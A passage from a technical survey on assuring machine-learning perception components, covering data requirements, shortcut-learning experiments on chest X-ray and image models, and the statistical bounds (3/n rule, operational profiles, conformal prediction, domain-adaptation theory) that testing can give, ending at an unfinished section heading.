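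The same interviewee described projects in which such a requirement might have helped. The client had used the same data to train a model and to monitor the staff who entered it. Staff entered whatever suited the company's incentive scheme, so a model that had seemed to perform well in development was useless in operation. The developers had implicitly assumed that the records described what had really happened.

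Later studies examined safety-critical systems. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed two academics and eight practitioners from five companies. Six of the ten said they lacked requirements for data variety or criteria for when a dataset was complete. One pointed out that a requirement for images to contain a road does not specify the road's properties. Another recalled an agreement to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. A third asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow.

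In a separate study, *Automotive Perception Software Development*, Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people in seven sessions. The participants came from three vehicle manufacturers, a supplier and a company that labels images for others. (*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, by Habibullah et al. (2023), uses the same sessions, so the two papers are not independent evidence.) One participant said that customers typically ask for a system that should "never miss a single pedestrian, ever". He breaks this down into feasible requirements for each component, but the customer's demand does not determine what the training images should contain. Another participant asked how to tell whether a dataset had enough children and enough variety among them. Some teams write down how much data they need and in what proportions, but Heyn and colleagues found no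 common approach.

Part of the difficulty is that engineers need the operational design domain to decide which data to collect, but they often settle the domain during development. A safety engineer in the group study described repeatedly adding limits to the domain until the remaining hazardous situations were acceptable. A data requirement written at the start may therefore describe a domain that the team has since changed.

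New functions can also make documents out of date. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 16 people in 2025, mostly from the car industry. They argue that when a system begins to predict where objects will go, it gains implicit requirements, such as on reaction time, that teams may not document. This is plausible, but the claim about documentation is their own interpretation, since the interviewee they quote on the point says only that perception combines detection, tracking and prediction.

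Engineers have similar trouble specifying a runtime monitor, a separate check that runs while a system is in use and responds when an assumption seems to fail. To write its trigger conditions, they need to know how the learned component fails. Four of the ten people in the first Heyn study could see only the component's inputs and outputs, and one of them blamed a supplier that would not disclose the details. Five of the ten had difficulty defining suitable measures and limits, such as what confidence score is good enough.

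Even when people write requirements down, a safety reviewer may not find them. *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023), an international survey, found that requirements were most often documented in interactive notebooks, files in which data scientists mix code, results and comments. An assumption recorded only in a notebook may be as hard for an outsider to find as the one in the Ariane documents.

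The interviews are good evidence that experienced people find data requirements hard to write, and they help to explain why. They are weaker evidence of how common the problem is, because the samples are small and most of the automotive studies come from researchers in Gothenburg who recruited largely through their industry contacts. The interviews also cannot show whether unrecorded assumptions cause harm, because nobody compared the failures of systems with and without written data requirements. Unrecorded assumptions may be true, and Boeing recorded one that was false. The sceptical data scientist could be right that specifying the data does not help.

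### Deriving a data requirement from knowledge of a machine

Engineers can sometimes derive a data requirement from what they already know about the equipment. Heyn, Mao and colleagues tried this in three workshops with two Siemens engineers (*Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, 2025). Their example was a device that attaches to an electric motor and uses a trained model to detect cooling faults. The requirement was that the device should raise an alarm indoors when the cooling system behaves abnormally.

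The engineers listed what they knew and drew it as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A cooling fault raises the motor's temperature. A broken fan blade makes the motor vibrate and can also reduce the airflow, which causes a cooling fault. Vibration and cooling faults therefore tend to occur together, although vibration does not cause cooling faults. If every vibrating motor in the training data also had a cooling fault, the model could learn to treat vibration as proof of a cooling fault.

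This reasoning led to the requirement that the training data include motors that vibrate because of a mechanical fault but still cool properly. The diagram also showed that room temperature affects the sensor, so the data must cover different room temperatures. The diagram can also be checked during operation. Vibration should be unrelated to room temperature, so if the two begin to rise and fall together, the assumptions behind the diagram may no longer hold.

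Each requirement has a reason that a reviewer can challenge, unlike a requirement for "varying weather conditions". Heyn and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on such data works better, and they acknowledge that engineers need a way to tell when a diagram contains enough variables. The motor is also a favourable case, because the engineers could name the main causes and measure most of their effects, whereas nobody has a comparable list of everything that affects how a pedestrian looks to a camera.

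### Instructions for the people who label the images

A data requirement also has to tell annotators, the people who label the images, what to do in doubtful cases. For *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people from six companies and four research organisations about these instructions. In 16 of the 19 interviews, people described gaps in how the instructions covered rare or ambiguous cases. For example, the instructions might not say whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Interviewees also said that annotators skipped difficult cases to meet quotas, and one reported that manual checks had fallen from 10% of the work to 5%. Saeeda and colleagues write that companies keep their instructions under version control, but one interviewee could not trace which version had caused which problem.

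*A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025) proposes two documents to address this. The first is a "negotiation card", on which the developers and the annotation company agree on the system's purpose, the mix of situations in the dataset, the definitions of the classes and the quality checks. The second turns these agreements into rules, each stating when it applies, what the annotator must do, why, and how someone will check the result.

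Their worked example is an emergency brake for city traffic. When a pedestrian's lower half is hidden, the annotator must draw the box around the whole estimated body, because the software that predicts the person's path needs the position of the feet. The annotator must ignore reflections in shop windows because they could cause false braking. The card also requires at least 5% of the road users to be children and 10% to be wheelchair users. SMIRK's development data contained no children, so it would have failed this requirement.

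This kind of document still leaves questions open. Peng and colleagues do not derive the 5% from the braking requirement, so a reviewer cannot tell whether 2% would be enough or 20% too few. They define a pedestrian as any live person "on foot (walking, running, standing)", which leaves it unclear whether an annotator should label someone who has fallen in the road as a pedestrian. But because the definition is written down, a reviewer can notice the gap before anyone trains a detector on the labels.

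Peng and colleagues have so far evaluated the proposal only on paper, by comparing it with 18 types of labelling error from *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), which lists the same interviewees as *RE for AI in Practice*. They judged that the card addressed 29 of the 44 root causes behind these errors and the individual rules addressed 18, with some overlap. Neither document prevents annotator fatigue. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, describes requirements methods for machine learning as weakly evaluated in general. Peng and colleagues plan to try the documents in working annotation projects and measure whether the labels improve.

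## Experiments on what trained models take from their data

Engineers can't read a learned assumption directly from a network's weights, but they can test for one by changing only one factor that should not affect the answer and measuring how much the output changes. For example, to find out whether a pedestrian detector depends on a typical roadside background, they could cut a person out of a street photograph, paste the figure into a picture of a petrol station and compare the detector's scores. They would also need to paste the figure onto another ordinary street, because the cutting and pasting might confuse the detector. If the score drops only at the petrol station, the detector depends on the background, even if it is accurate on held-out images.

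Many such experiments look for a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the world. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes three types of "stress test", its term for an evaluation with inputs designed to probe a model's behaviour. Contrastive tests alter individual inputs, as in the petrol station example. Stratified tests compare accuracy between groups within a test set, such as adults and children. Shifted tests measure accuracy on data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as pictures from another camera. Stratified and shifted tests are easier to run because nobody has to edit images, but two groups of images usually differ in several ways at once, so a gap in accuracy shows that something is wrong without identifying the cause.

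### Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a model on images from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, was 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

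The score of 0.931 was misleading even without the comparison with Indiana. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. The combined score could exceed both because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were positive for pneumonia, against 1.2% of NIH's. A network that identified only the hospital would already rank most of the pneumonia cases above most of the others. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking the images by hospital alone gives a score of 0.861.

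A separate network trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, but most regions of an image were enough to identify the source. This result shows that the images contain information about the hospital, but it doesn't show that the pneumonia network used it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) also distinguishes cues that a model encodes from cues that it relies on, and recommends testing for reliance by changing the cue while preserving the clinical content.

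Zech and colleagues tested for reliance by assembling five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Score on new images from both | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
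| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, knowing the hospital did not help predict the disease, and the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. The more the rates differed, the better it scored at those hospitals and the worse it scored in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so each figure in the last column is imprecise (the 0.641 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.73). But the Indiana scores drop in whichever direction the rates differ, which would be an odd coincidence if the network were not using the hospital to make its predictions.

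### COVID-19 detectors and the marker in the corner

In the first year of the pandemic, several teams published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive and negative images from different collections, so any systematic difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way, using 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative images from NIH. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. Using simpler networks or a stricter definition of a positive case did not improve the results.

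Maps of the most influential pixels often highlighted the left-or-right markers, whose style differed between the collections. To test the markers' influence, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image and changed nothing else. The network's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. To test whether pasting anything into an X-ray might have a similar effect, the team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more.

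Testing in a new hospital would not have exposed every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, in both the original and the Spanish images. If one sex has more COVID-19 in both places, a network can use sex as a shortcut and still score well in the second. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. In the University of Washington Allen School's announcement of the work (2021), DeGrave considered clinical use of such models "rare or nonexistent", so they probably misled few doctors.

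### Same data, different assumptions

In both X-ray studies, the data rewarded a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues examined a less obvious problem that can arise even when the data suit the task. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models with equally good held-out accuracy.

Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of

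β − 1/D

where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days for which that person stays infectious. Case counts from the first weeks fix the difference but not the two values. For illustration, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second predicts less than 5%. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such models from different starting values and got peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

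They then looked for the same effect in image recognition. They trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number a computer uses to generate arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. For comparison, they took BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images, and trained 30 copies of it on ImageNet with different random choices in this final stage. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

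| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual positions and settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs. On pixelated ones, the spread in accuracy was about twenty times as wide, and a copy's held-out accuracy gave little indication of how well it would do. For objects in unusual settings, the copies' average scores stayed close together, but two copies typically gave different answers for 51% of the images, compared with about 25% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

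D'Amour and colleagues got a similar result when they trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, varying only the random start of the final training stage. The networks' scores varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from this camera type, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the extra variation.

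The seed experiments show that networks can behave differently even when they are trained with the same code on the same images. An auditor who finds that everyone in a dataset stands upright therefore still has to test the finished detector to learn whether it depends on upright posture. If the developers retrain it with a new seed, they need to repeat the test, even if the images are the same.

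An audit of the data can still be informative when a shortcut improves accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink with which doctors had marked suspicious spots. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, so using it improved accuracy on the held-out images too. An auditor who notices ink in such a dataset has good reason to expect every copy of the network to rely on it. The seed matters most where the shortcut and the proper feature predict the label equally well. The image experiments are strong evidence that held-out accuracy does not determine important behaviour. However, they measured how differently the copies performed without identifying what each one had assumed, so they do not show, for example, that one copy relied on fine texture and another on outline.

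### How much larger pretrained models help

Developers now often start with a network pretrained on a very large general dataset, then train it further on their own smaller dataset. BiT, one such network, was nearly three times as accurate as ResNet-50 on pixelated images and five times as accurate on images with altered contrast. But the BiT copies still differed from one another, and on altered contrast they differed more than the ResNet-50 copies did. BiT is also a bigger network, so pretraining may not account for all of the improvement.

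In a more recent and harder test of pretrained models, described in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, to tell waterbirds from landbirds. All 2,066 training images showed waterbirds over water or landbirds over land. The test images showed both kinds of bird on both backgrounds. In the worst of the four combinations, accuracy was 51.6%, about chance.

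A correction showed that the network could recognise the birds. The team put 64 birds on both backgrounds and measured how much the background changed the network's internal values on average. During training, they penalised the network whenever its answer depended on that difference. Accuracy in the worst combination of bird and background rose to between 93% and 97.7%. Neither the original labels nor pretraining had led the network to rely on the bird rather than the background. The correction worked because the team already knew that the background was the problem.

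Fel and colleagues repeated the exercise with RAD-DINO, a network pretrained for radiology. The task was to detect a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest drain, a tube clearly visible on an X-ray. In the 1,152 training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did. Accuracy in the worst-performing test group was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% after training on balanced data. Each test group had only 25 patients, so these figures are rough.

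A perfect correlation is an extreme case. In ordinary hospital data, some patients with a collapsed lung have no drain, so a network can do better by also using the appearance of the lung. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models that had learned from X-rays and, in most cases, written reports. Five were better at detecting a collapsed lung when the patients who had one also had drains, by between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The sixth showed no such advantage, but this is little evidence of robustness, because it did no better than guessing at the same task on another dataset.

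The gap may be smaller in some newer models. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on top of MedCLIP, one of those six models. Its area under the curve was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. They cite figures of 0.940 and 0.770 for an older network, but the two set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison. The drain labels were also unreliable. A program had assigned them for patients without a collapsed lung, and when the researchers looked at five images, they found drains in three labelled "no drain". Such errors mix the two groups and can make a gap look smaller than it is.

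*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) instead used a contrastive test, in which an image generator added one abnormality to a normal X-ray and the researchers checked whether a model's scores for other diseases also changed. In one large pretrained model, ElixrB, the scores for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Another, Ark+, was less affected overall, but adding a lung mass raised its scores for every other condition by 20 to 58 points. Flaws in the edited images may explain part of these increases. Radiologists found that the generator had also enlarged the heart in 35% to 50% of cases for most conditions, and a model that responds to an enlarged heart is not necessarily using a shortcut.

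Pretraining therefore seems to improve average robustness a good deal, but it does not reliably remove a shortcut that works on the later training data. These experiments used photographs and X-rays, so they do not show how much pretraining would help a pedestrian detector.

### Searching for assumptions nobody has named

All these experiments tested a feature that researchers already suspected, such as the hospital, the background or the drain. Other methods try to find such features. Some search for error slices, which are groups of inputs that share a characteristic and on which the model often fails. *HiBug2* (2025) describes two approaches. Older methods collect the failures, group those with similar neural network representations, and have a person or a captioning program describe each group. Newer methods first tag every image with attributes, such as "night" or "wet road", and then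 look for combinations of tags with many errors. *HiBug2* cites three studies in which the older methods often failed to produce coherent groups.

For a safety engineer, a group is useful only if it suggests what to fix. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) judged three existing methods by this standard, with the operational design domain as the reference. The methods found groups with high error rates, but their descriptions of the groups were not clear enough to act on. One method, DOMINO, put 64% of the objects or features the network had missed into a single group, which tells an engineer very little about what to fix. The paper's own method searches only along dimensions people chose beforehand. This makes its results easier to understand, but it cannot find weaknesses outside those dimensions. The existing methods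 may have found some of these without describing them clearly.

A single road image may contain a dozen pedestrians, and an error rate for the whole image does not show which of them the detector missed. *GH-ESD* (2025) generates hypotheses about which objects cause errors, then checks them against regions of the image using a model that handles both images and text. It also introduces what it describes as the first benchmark for finding failures on individual objects, so there is little independent evidence yet of how well any method does this.

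Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, started from the test data instead of the failures. For a network that recognises stop signs, they listed conditions such as weather, lighting and sign size, and measured which combinations were missing from a standard test set. When they added images to fill the gaps, performance fell, both for this network and for a second one that finds railway tracks, so the original test sets had missed some weaknesses. The fall does not estimate how often the networks would fail in use, because the method favours difficult images. People also have to filter the suggested combinations, since some may be implausible, such as sunshine, snow and a rainbow in one scene.

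Another approach is to look for human-readable concepts inside the network. Fel and colleagues tried this on the collapsed-lung task with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's internal values as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable. From a dictionary of 12,288, they kept the 120 that best separated patients with and without a collapsed lung, then asked a language model to describe each feature and rate how likely it was to be a false cue.

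The language model had no drain labels, but it gave high ratings to several features that responded to chest drains. It also picked out electrode leads, image borders and text printed on the image. When the researchers used these features to correct the network, accuracy in the worst group matched or exceeded the 56.0% from balanced training.

The result is promising, but the test conditions favoured the method. The researchers had built the drain shortcut into the data, and the instructions to the language model mentioned medical equipment. The correction also used 600 more X-rays that the researchers had balanced by drain status, which a team unaware of the drains could not have done.

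A concept search can also miss a concept that is present. In the bird experiment, Fel and colleagues tried to erase the background from one of the network's middle layers with an existing method. A simple test for the background then scored 0.59, close to chance, but a more flexible test on the same layer still scored above 0.98. Two layers further on, the simple test could detect the background again. A reviewer who used only the simple test on that one layer would have wrongly concluded that the information was gone.

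### Factors that nobody thought to vary

An experiment can show that a model depends on a factor only if someone varied that factor. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from those of its wards with 100% accuracy. One reason was that the emergency department's scanners came from a different manufacturer and the hospital stored their images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, so a network could have used the type of scanner as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia within a single hospital, and a team that compared only hospitals would have missed this.

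Engineers can use written knowledge to choose which factors to vary in an experiment. Heyn and colleagues worked with Siemens engineers to draw a diagram of an electric motor. It implies that once the fault detector has its sensor readings, room temperature should make no further difference to its output. Engineers can test this by causing the same fault in a warm room and a cold one and comparing how often it is detected. But the diagram can only suggest tests for influences the engineers included.

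Automatic searches have similar limits. A method that groups failures can find only those that the test images trigger. *HiBug2* tries to predict errors beyond the available images, a problem it says earlier work often overlooked. A search through tags is limited by the list of tags, and a search through concepts is limited by the dictionary and by whoever decides which concepts look suspicious.

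A clean result is evidence only about the shortcuts tested for. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each look for one named shortcut in a dataset. The networks showed that sharpness and contrast could reveal the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but detected neither shortcut in three other collections. Those three collections could still contain shortcuts for which nobody had built a detector. Similarly, an engineer who has tested a pedestrian detector at night, in rain and in front of petrol stations still does not know how it responds to someone in a wheelchair.

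## What statistical testing can guarantee, and the assumption it rests on

Statistical testing can measure the combined effect of factors that nobody thought to vary. Suppose engineers pick test cases at random from the situations in which a pedestrian detector will work. People in wheelchairs will then appear in the tests about as often as on the road, even if nobody thought to include them. The measured failure rate therefore includes failures caused by every learned assumption, whether or not anyone has identified it, and engineers can measure it without knowing anything about the network's weights. But the method relies on one large assumption, that the test cases are drawn independently from the same mix of situations the detector will meet in operation.

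If that assumption holds, testing gives a strong guarantee that applies equally to a neural network, a hand-written program or a radiologist. With n test cases, the probability that the measured failure rate differs from the true one by more than √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) is at most δ. For 10,000 cases and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is about 1.4 percentage points.

### The bound after a clean run

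Safety engineers often hope to see no failures at all, and for that case there is a sharper bound. Let p be the probability that the component fails on a random case from operation. It passes one case with probability 1 − p and n independent cases with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p for which a clean run still has a 5% chance satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than this, the chance of n tests all passing would be less than 5%.

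Doctors use the same formula. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with 100 trouble-free operations can rule out a complication rate above 3%, but not one of 2%.

The formula also shows why testing cannot support the most demanding safety targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear in a single copy, or 114,000 years with ten copies tested side by side. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that an observer who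 has seen a program run for 1,000 hours without failure, and has no other evidence, should expect an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000 hours. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest safety level but states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

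The bound also requires that the tests are independent and that the component stays the same, and both conditions are easy to break with learned components. If 30,000 test images come from 300 drives, and the detector tends to pass or fail a whole drive at once, the team has closer to 300 tests, and the bound rises from 0.01% to 1%. Littlewood and Strigini observed that a repair to ordinary software can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the repair is another long run without failure. The same applies to a retrained network, and the new run needs fresh test cases.

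### When the tests leave something out

Suppose now that the detector passes 30,000 independent tests without a failure. The bound is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. But the tests contain no example of some condition, such as people sitting or lying in the road, that makes up 2% of the cases the detector meets in operation, and the detector fails in 40% of those. (The figures are illustrative.) Its failure rate in operation is

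0.98 × (rate in the tested conditions) + 0.02 × 0.40

The second term alone is 0.8%, so the true rate is at least eighty times the bound. The engineers calculated the bound correctly, but they applied it to a different mix of situations from the one the 30,000 tests were drawn from.

Running more tests of the same kind widens the gap between the bound and the actual failure rate. After three million clean tests, the bound on the failure rate is one in a million, but the detector still fails in at least 0.8% of cases, which is 8,000 times the bound. A random sample of 373 cases from real operation would have had a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

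The engineers could add the missing conditions to the calculation explicitly. Let w be the share of operation that lies outside the tested conditions. If they know nothing about how the detector behaves there, they have to allow for failure every time, and the bound becomes

(1 − w) × 3/n + w

To claim a failure rate below 2 in 10,000 after 30,000 clean tests, they need evidence that w is no more than about 1 in 10,000. This makes the assumption about coverage explicit and gives it a number. They could test it by checking whether randomly chosen recordings from operation fall within the tested conditions, which takes less work than labelling every pedestrian. But they would again need about 30,000 recordings without an exception, and a reviewer can notice an exception only by recognising that the difference matters. If the list of tested conditions recorded only the hospital and the patient's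 age, images from the scanner that stored its X-rays with black and white reversed would have passed as ordinary chest X-rays.

Some probabilistic proofs about a complete vehicle or aircraft use a tested failure rate as a premise, so they depend on the same assumption about the mix.

### Weighting the tests by an operational profile

If the tests contain every condition but in the wrong proportions, engineers can correct the overall failure rate. They need an operational profile, which describes how often each condition occurs in use. They measure the failure rate for each condition, multiply it by that condition's share of operation, and add up the products.

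Suppose a detector fails in 0.1% of daytime cases and 2% of night-time cases. If a tenth of the tests took place at night, the overall failure rate in testing is 0.29%. If the cars will do 40% of their driving at night, the same daytime and night-time rates give an expected failure rate of 0.86% in operation, about three times as high.

Littlewood and Strigini stressed that reliability in this sense belongs to a product in a particular environment. Testing against an operational profile was established practice for conventional software long before engineers tried it on neural networks. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) proposed a method for learned classifiers in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They knew of only two recent papers that used operational profiles in testing such components. Their method estimates the probability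 that a classifier gets a random operational input wrong. It combines the profile with measurements of how often small changes to an input alter the classifier's answer, so each test case also provides evidence about nearby inputs.

The correction fails if a condition has no test cases, because there is no failure rate to multiply, and it is weak if there are only a few. Drug regulators face the same problem with side effects that did not occur in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the 3/n rule applies to subgroups by age or gender as well as to the whole trial. If 300 of 30,000 failure-free road tests involve a child, the upper bound on the failure rate for tests involving children is 3/300, or 1%. To get the same bound for children as for the whole test set, a team needs 30,000 failure-free tests involving children.

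A finer-grained version weights each test case by how much more common such an input is in operation than in the tests. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reviews the underlying theory, which typically makes two assumptions. The first, called "covariate shift", is that the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input does not. The second is a limit on the weights, which rules out inputs that are common in use and almost absent from the tests. In the example of people lying in the road, no finite weight would be enough.

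Engineers also have to assume that the cases within each condition are alike in testing and operation. "Night" might mean lit city streets in the tests and unlit country roads in use. A more detailed profile would separate the two, but each condition would then have fewer tests and a weaker bound. Engineers choose the conditions explicitly, so weighting can correct for a learned assumption only if that assumption depends on a property they listed in the profile, such as darkness.

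### Conformal prediction

In conformal prediction, the component outputs a set of possible labels for each input, which may contain several labels when the prediction is uncertain. The method guarantees that the set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

Engineers start with a calibration set of, say, 999 labelled examples not used in training. They give each example a score that measures how badly the network did on it, for instance one minus the probability the network assigned to the correct label. They sort the scores and note the 900th smallest. For a new input, they predict the set of all labels whose scores are no greater than that value.

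The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new case is exchangeable with the 999 calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 is equally likely, then its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000. So it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. The argument needs no assumption about the network, so the guarantee holds even for a poor one. But a poor network's sets will contain so many labels that they are of little use.

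Exchangeability is a slightly weaker assumption than independent draws from one distribution, but it fails in the same circumstances. Suppose a method is guaranteed to have 99.9% coverage, but its calibration set lacks a condition that makes up 2% of operation. If the prediction sets omit the correct label in 40% of those cases and in 0.1% of the rest, they omit it in about 0.9% overall, nine times the 0.1% that the guarantee allows. Li and colleagues use conformal monitoring to illustrate what happens when the assumption of no distribution shift is false, and conclude that nobody can then trust the stated confidence.

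Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies only on average across all inputs. A method with 90% coverage could be wrong about every child if children make up less than a tenth of the cases. Engineers can calibrate separately for children, but they must first identify the group and collect examples of it, as with an operational profile.

Sometimes a team can make the condition true by design. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) uses conformal methods to decide which of a model's labels people can accept without checking. Annotators label a small subset of a large pool of images for calibration, and the method then applies to the rest. Both parts come from the same source, so shift generally does not arise. The paper offers no guarantee under shift, but it tests the method on photographs of altered brightness. As the alteration grew stronger, the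 method became worse at picking out correct labels, while the error rate among the labels it accepted changed relatively little. This result is encouraging for changes that make a network less confident, but it may not carry over to shortcuts, which can make a network confidently wrong, as the swapped X-ray markers did.

### A bound for a new domain without labels

Often a team has plenty of labelled data from one place and only unlabelled data from another. A hospital might have thousands of its own X-rays but no time to have specialists read them again before it installs a system trained elsewhere. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known bound for this situation. They call the place with labels the source, S, and the new place the target, T. For every classifier h in some class H, leaving aside a term for the limited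 number of samples,

error on T ≤ error on S + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The divergence d(S, T) measures how different the source and target inputs look to classifiers in H. Any two classifiers in H disagree with each other at some rate on the source and at some rate on the target. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two rates, over all pairs of classifiers in H. It doesn't depend on labels. Engineers can approximate a divergence of this kind by training a classifier to tell source images from target images. If that classifier does little better than guessing, the divergence is small.

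The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier in H can achieve. To see why the bound needs λ, let h* be the classifier that achieves it. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. Their rates of disagreement on the target and the source differ by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these terms up gives the bound.

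Estimating λ requires labels from the target, which the team lacks. In an extreme case, two hospitals could have identical collections of X-rays but opposite conventions for marking them, so every "yes" at one is a "no" at the other. The divergence is zero, and the difference can't be detected from unlabelled images. Any classifier that is right about a case in one hospital is wrong about it in the other, so λ is 1 and the bound allows an error of 100%. Less extreme versions are common, for instance when hospitals define sepsis differently or when annotators disagree about whether someone on a scooter is a pedestrian. A team that uses the bound therefore has to assume that λ is small and justify this from knowledge of the task.

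The other terms are also a problem for modern networks. The sampling term omitted from the formula above depends on the VC dimension of H, a measure of how many different patterns of answers its classifiers can produce. With a dimension of 1,000 and a million unlabelled images from each place, that term alone is about 0.68 at 95% confidence, and deep networks have far larger dimensions. A flexible class also makes the divergence large, because it contains classifiers that can separate almost any two collections of images. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) considers a version of the bound that uses the disagreement with h* directly. If the class is flexible enough for λ to be zero, this version reduces to the statement that the target error is at most the source error plus the difference between the two errors, which is true of any two numbers.

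Some methods try to shrink the divergence by reweighting the source data to resemble the target. In *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), Stavropoulos points out that this can increase λ by an arbitrary amount without the team noticing. Testing the model on labelled cases from the target is more reliable. The University of Michigan tested the Epic sepsis model this way, so it didn't need to estimate λ.

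### Algorithms that certify their accuracy or decline

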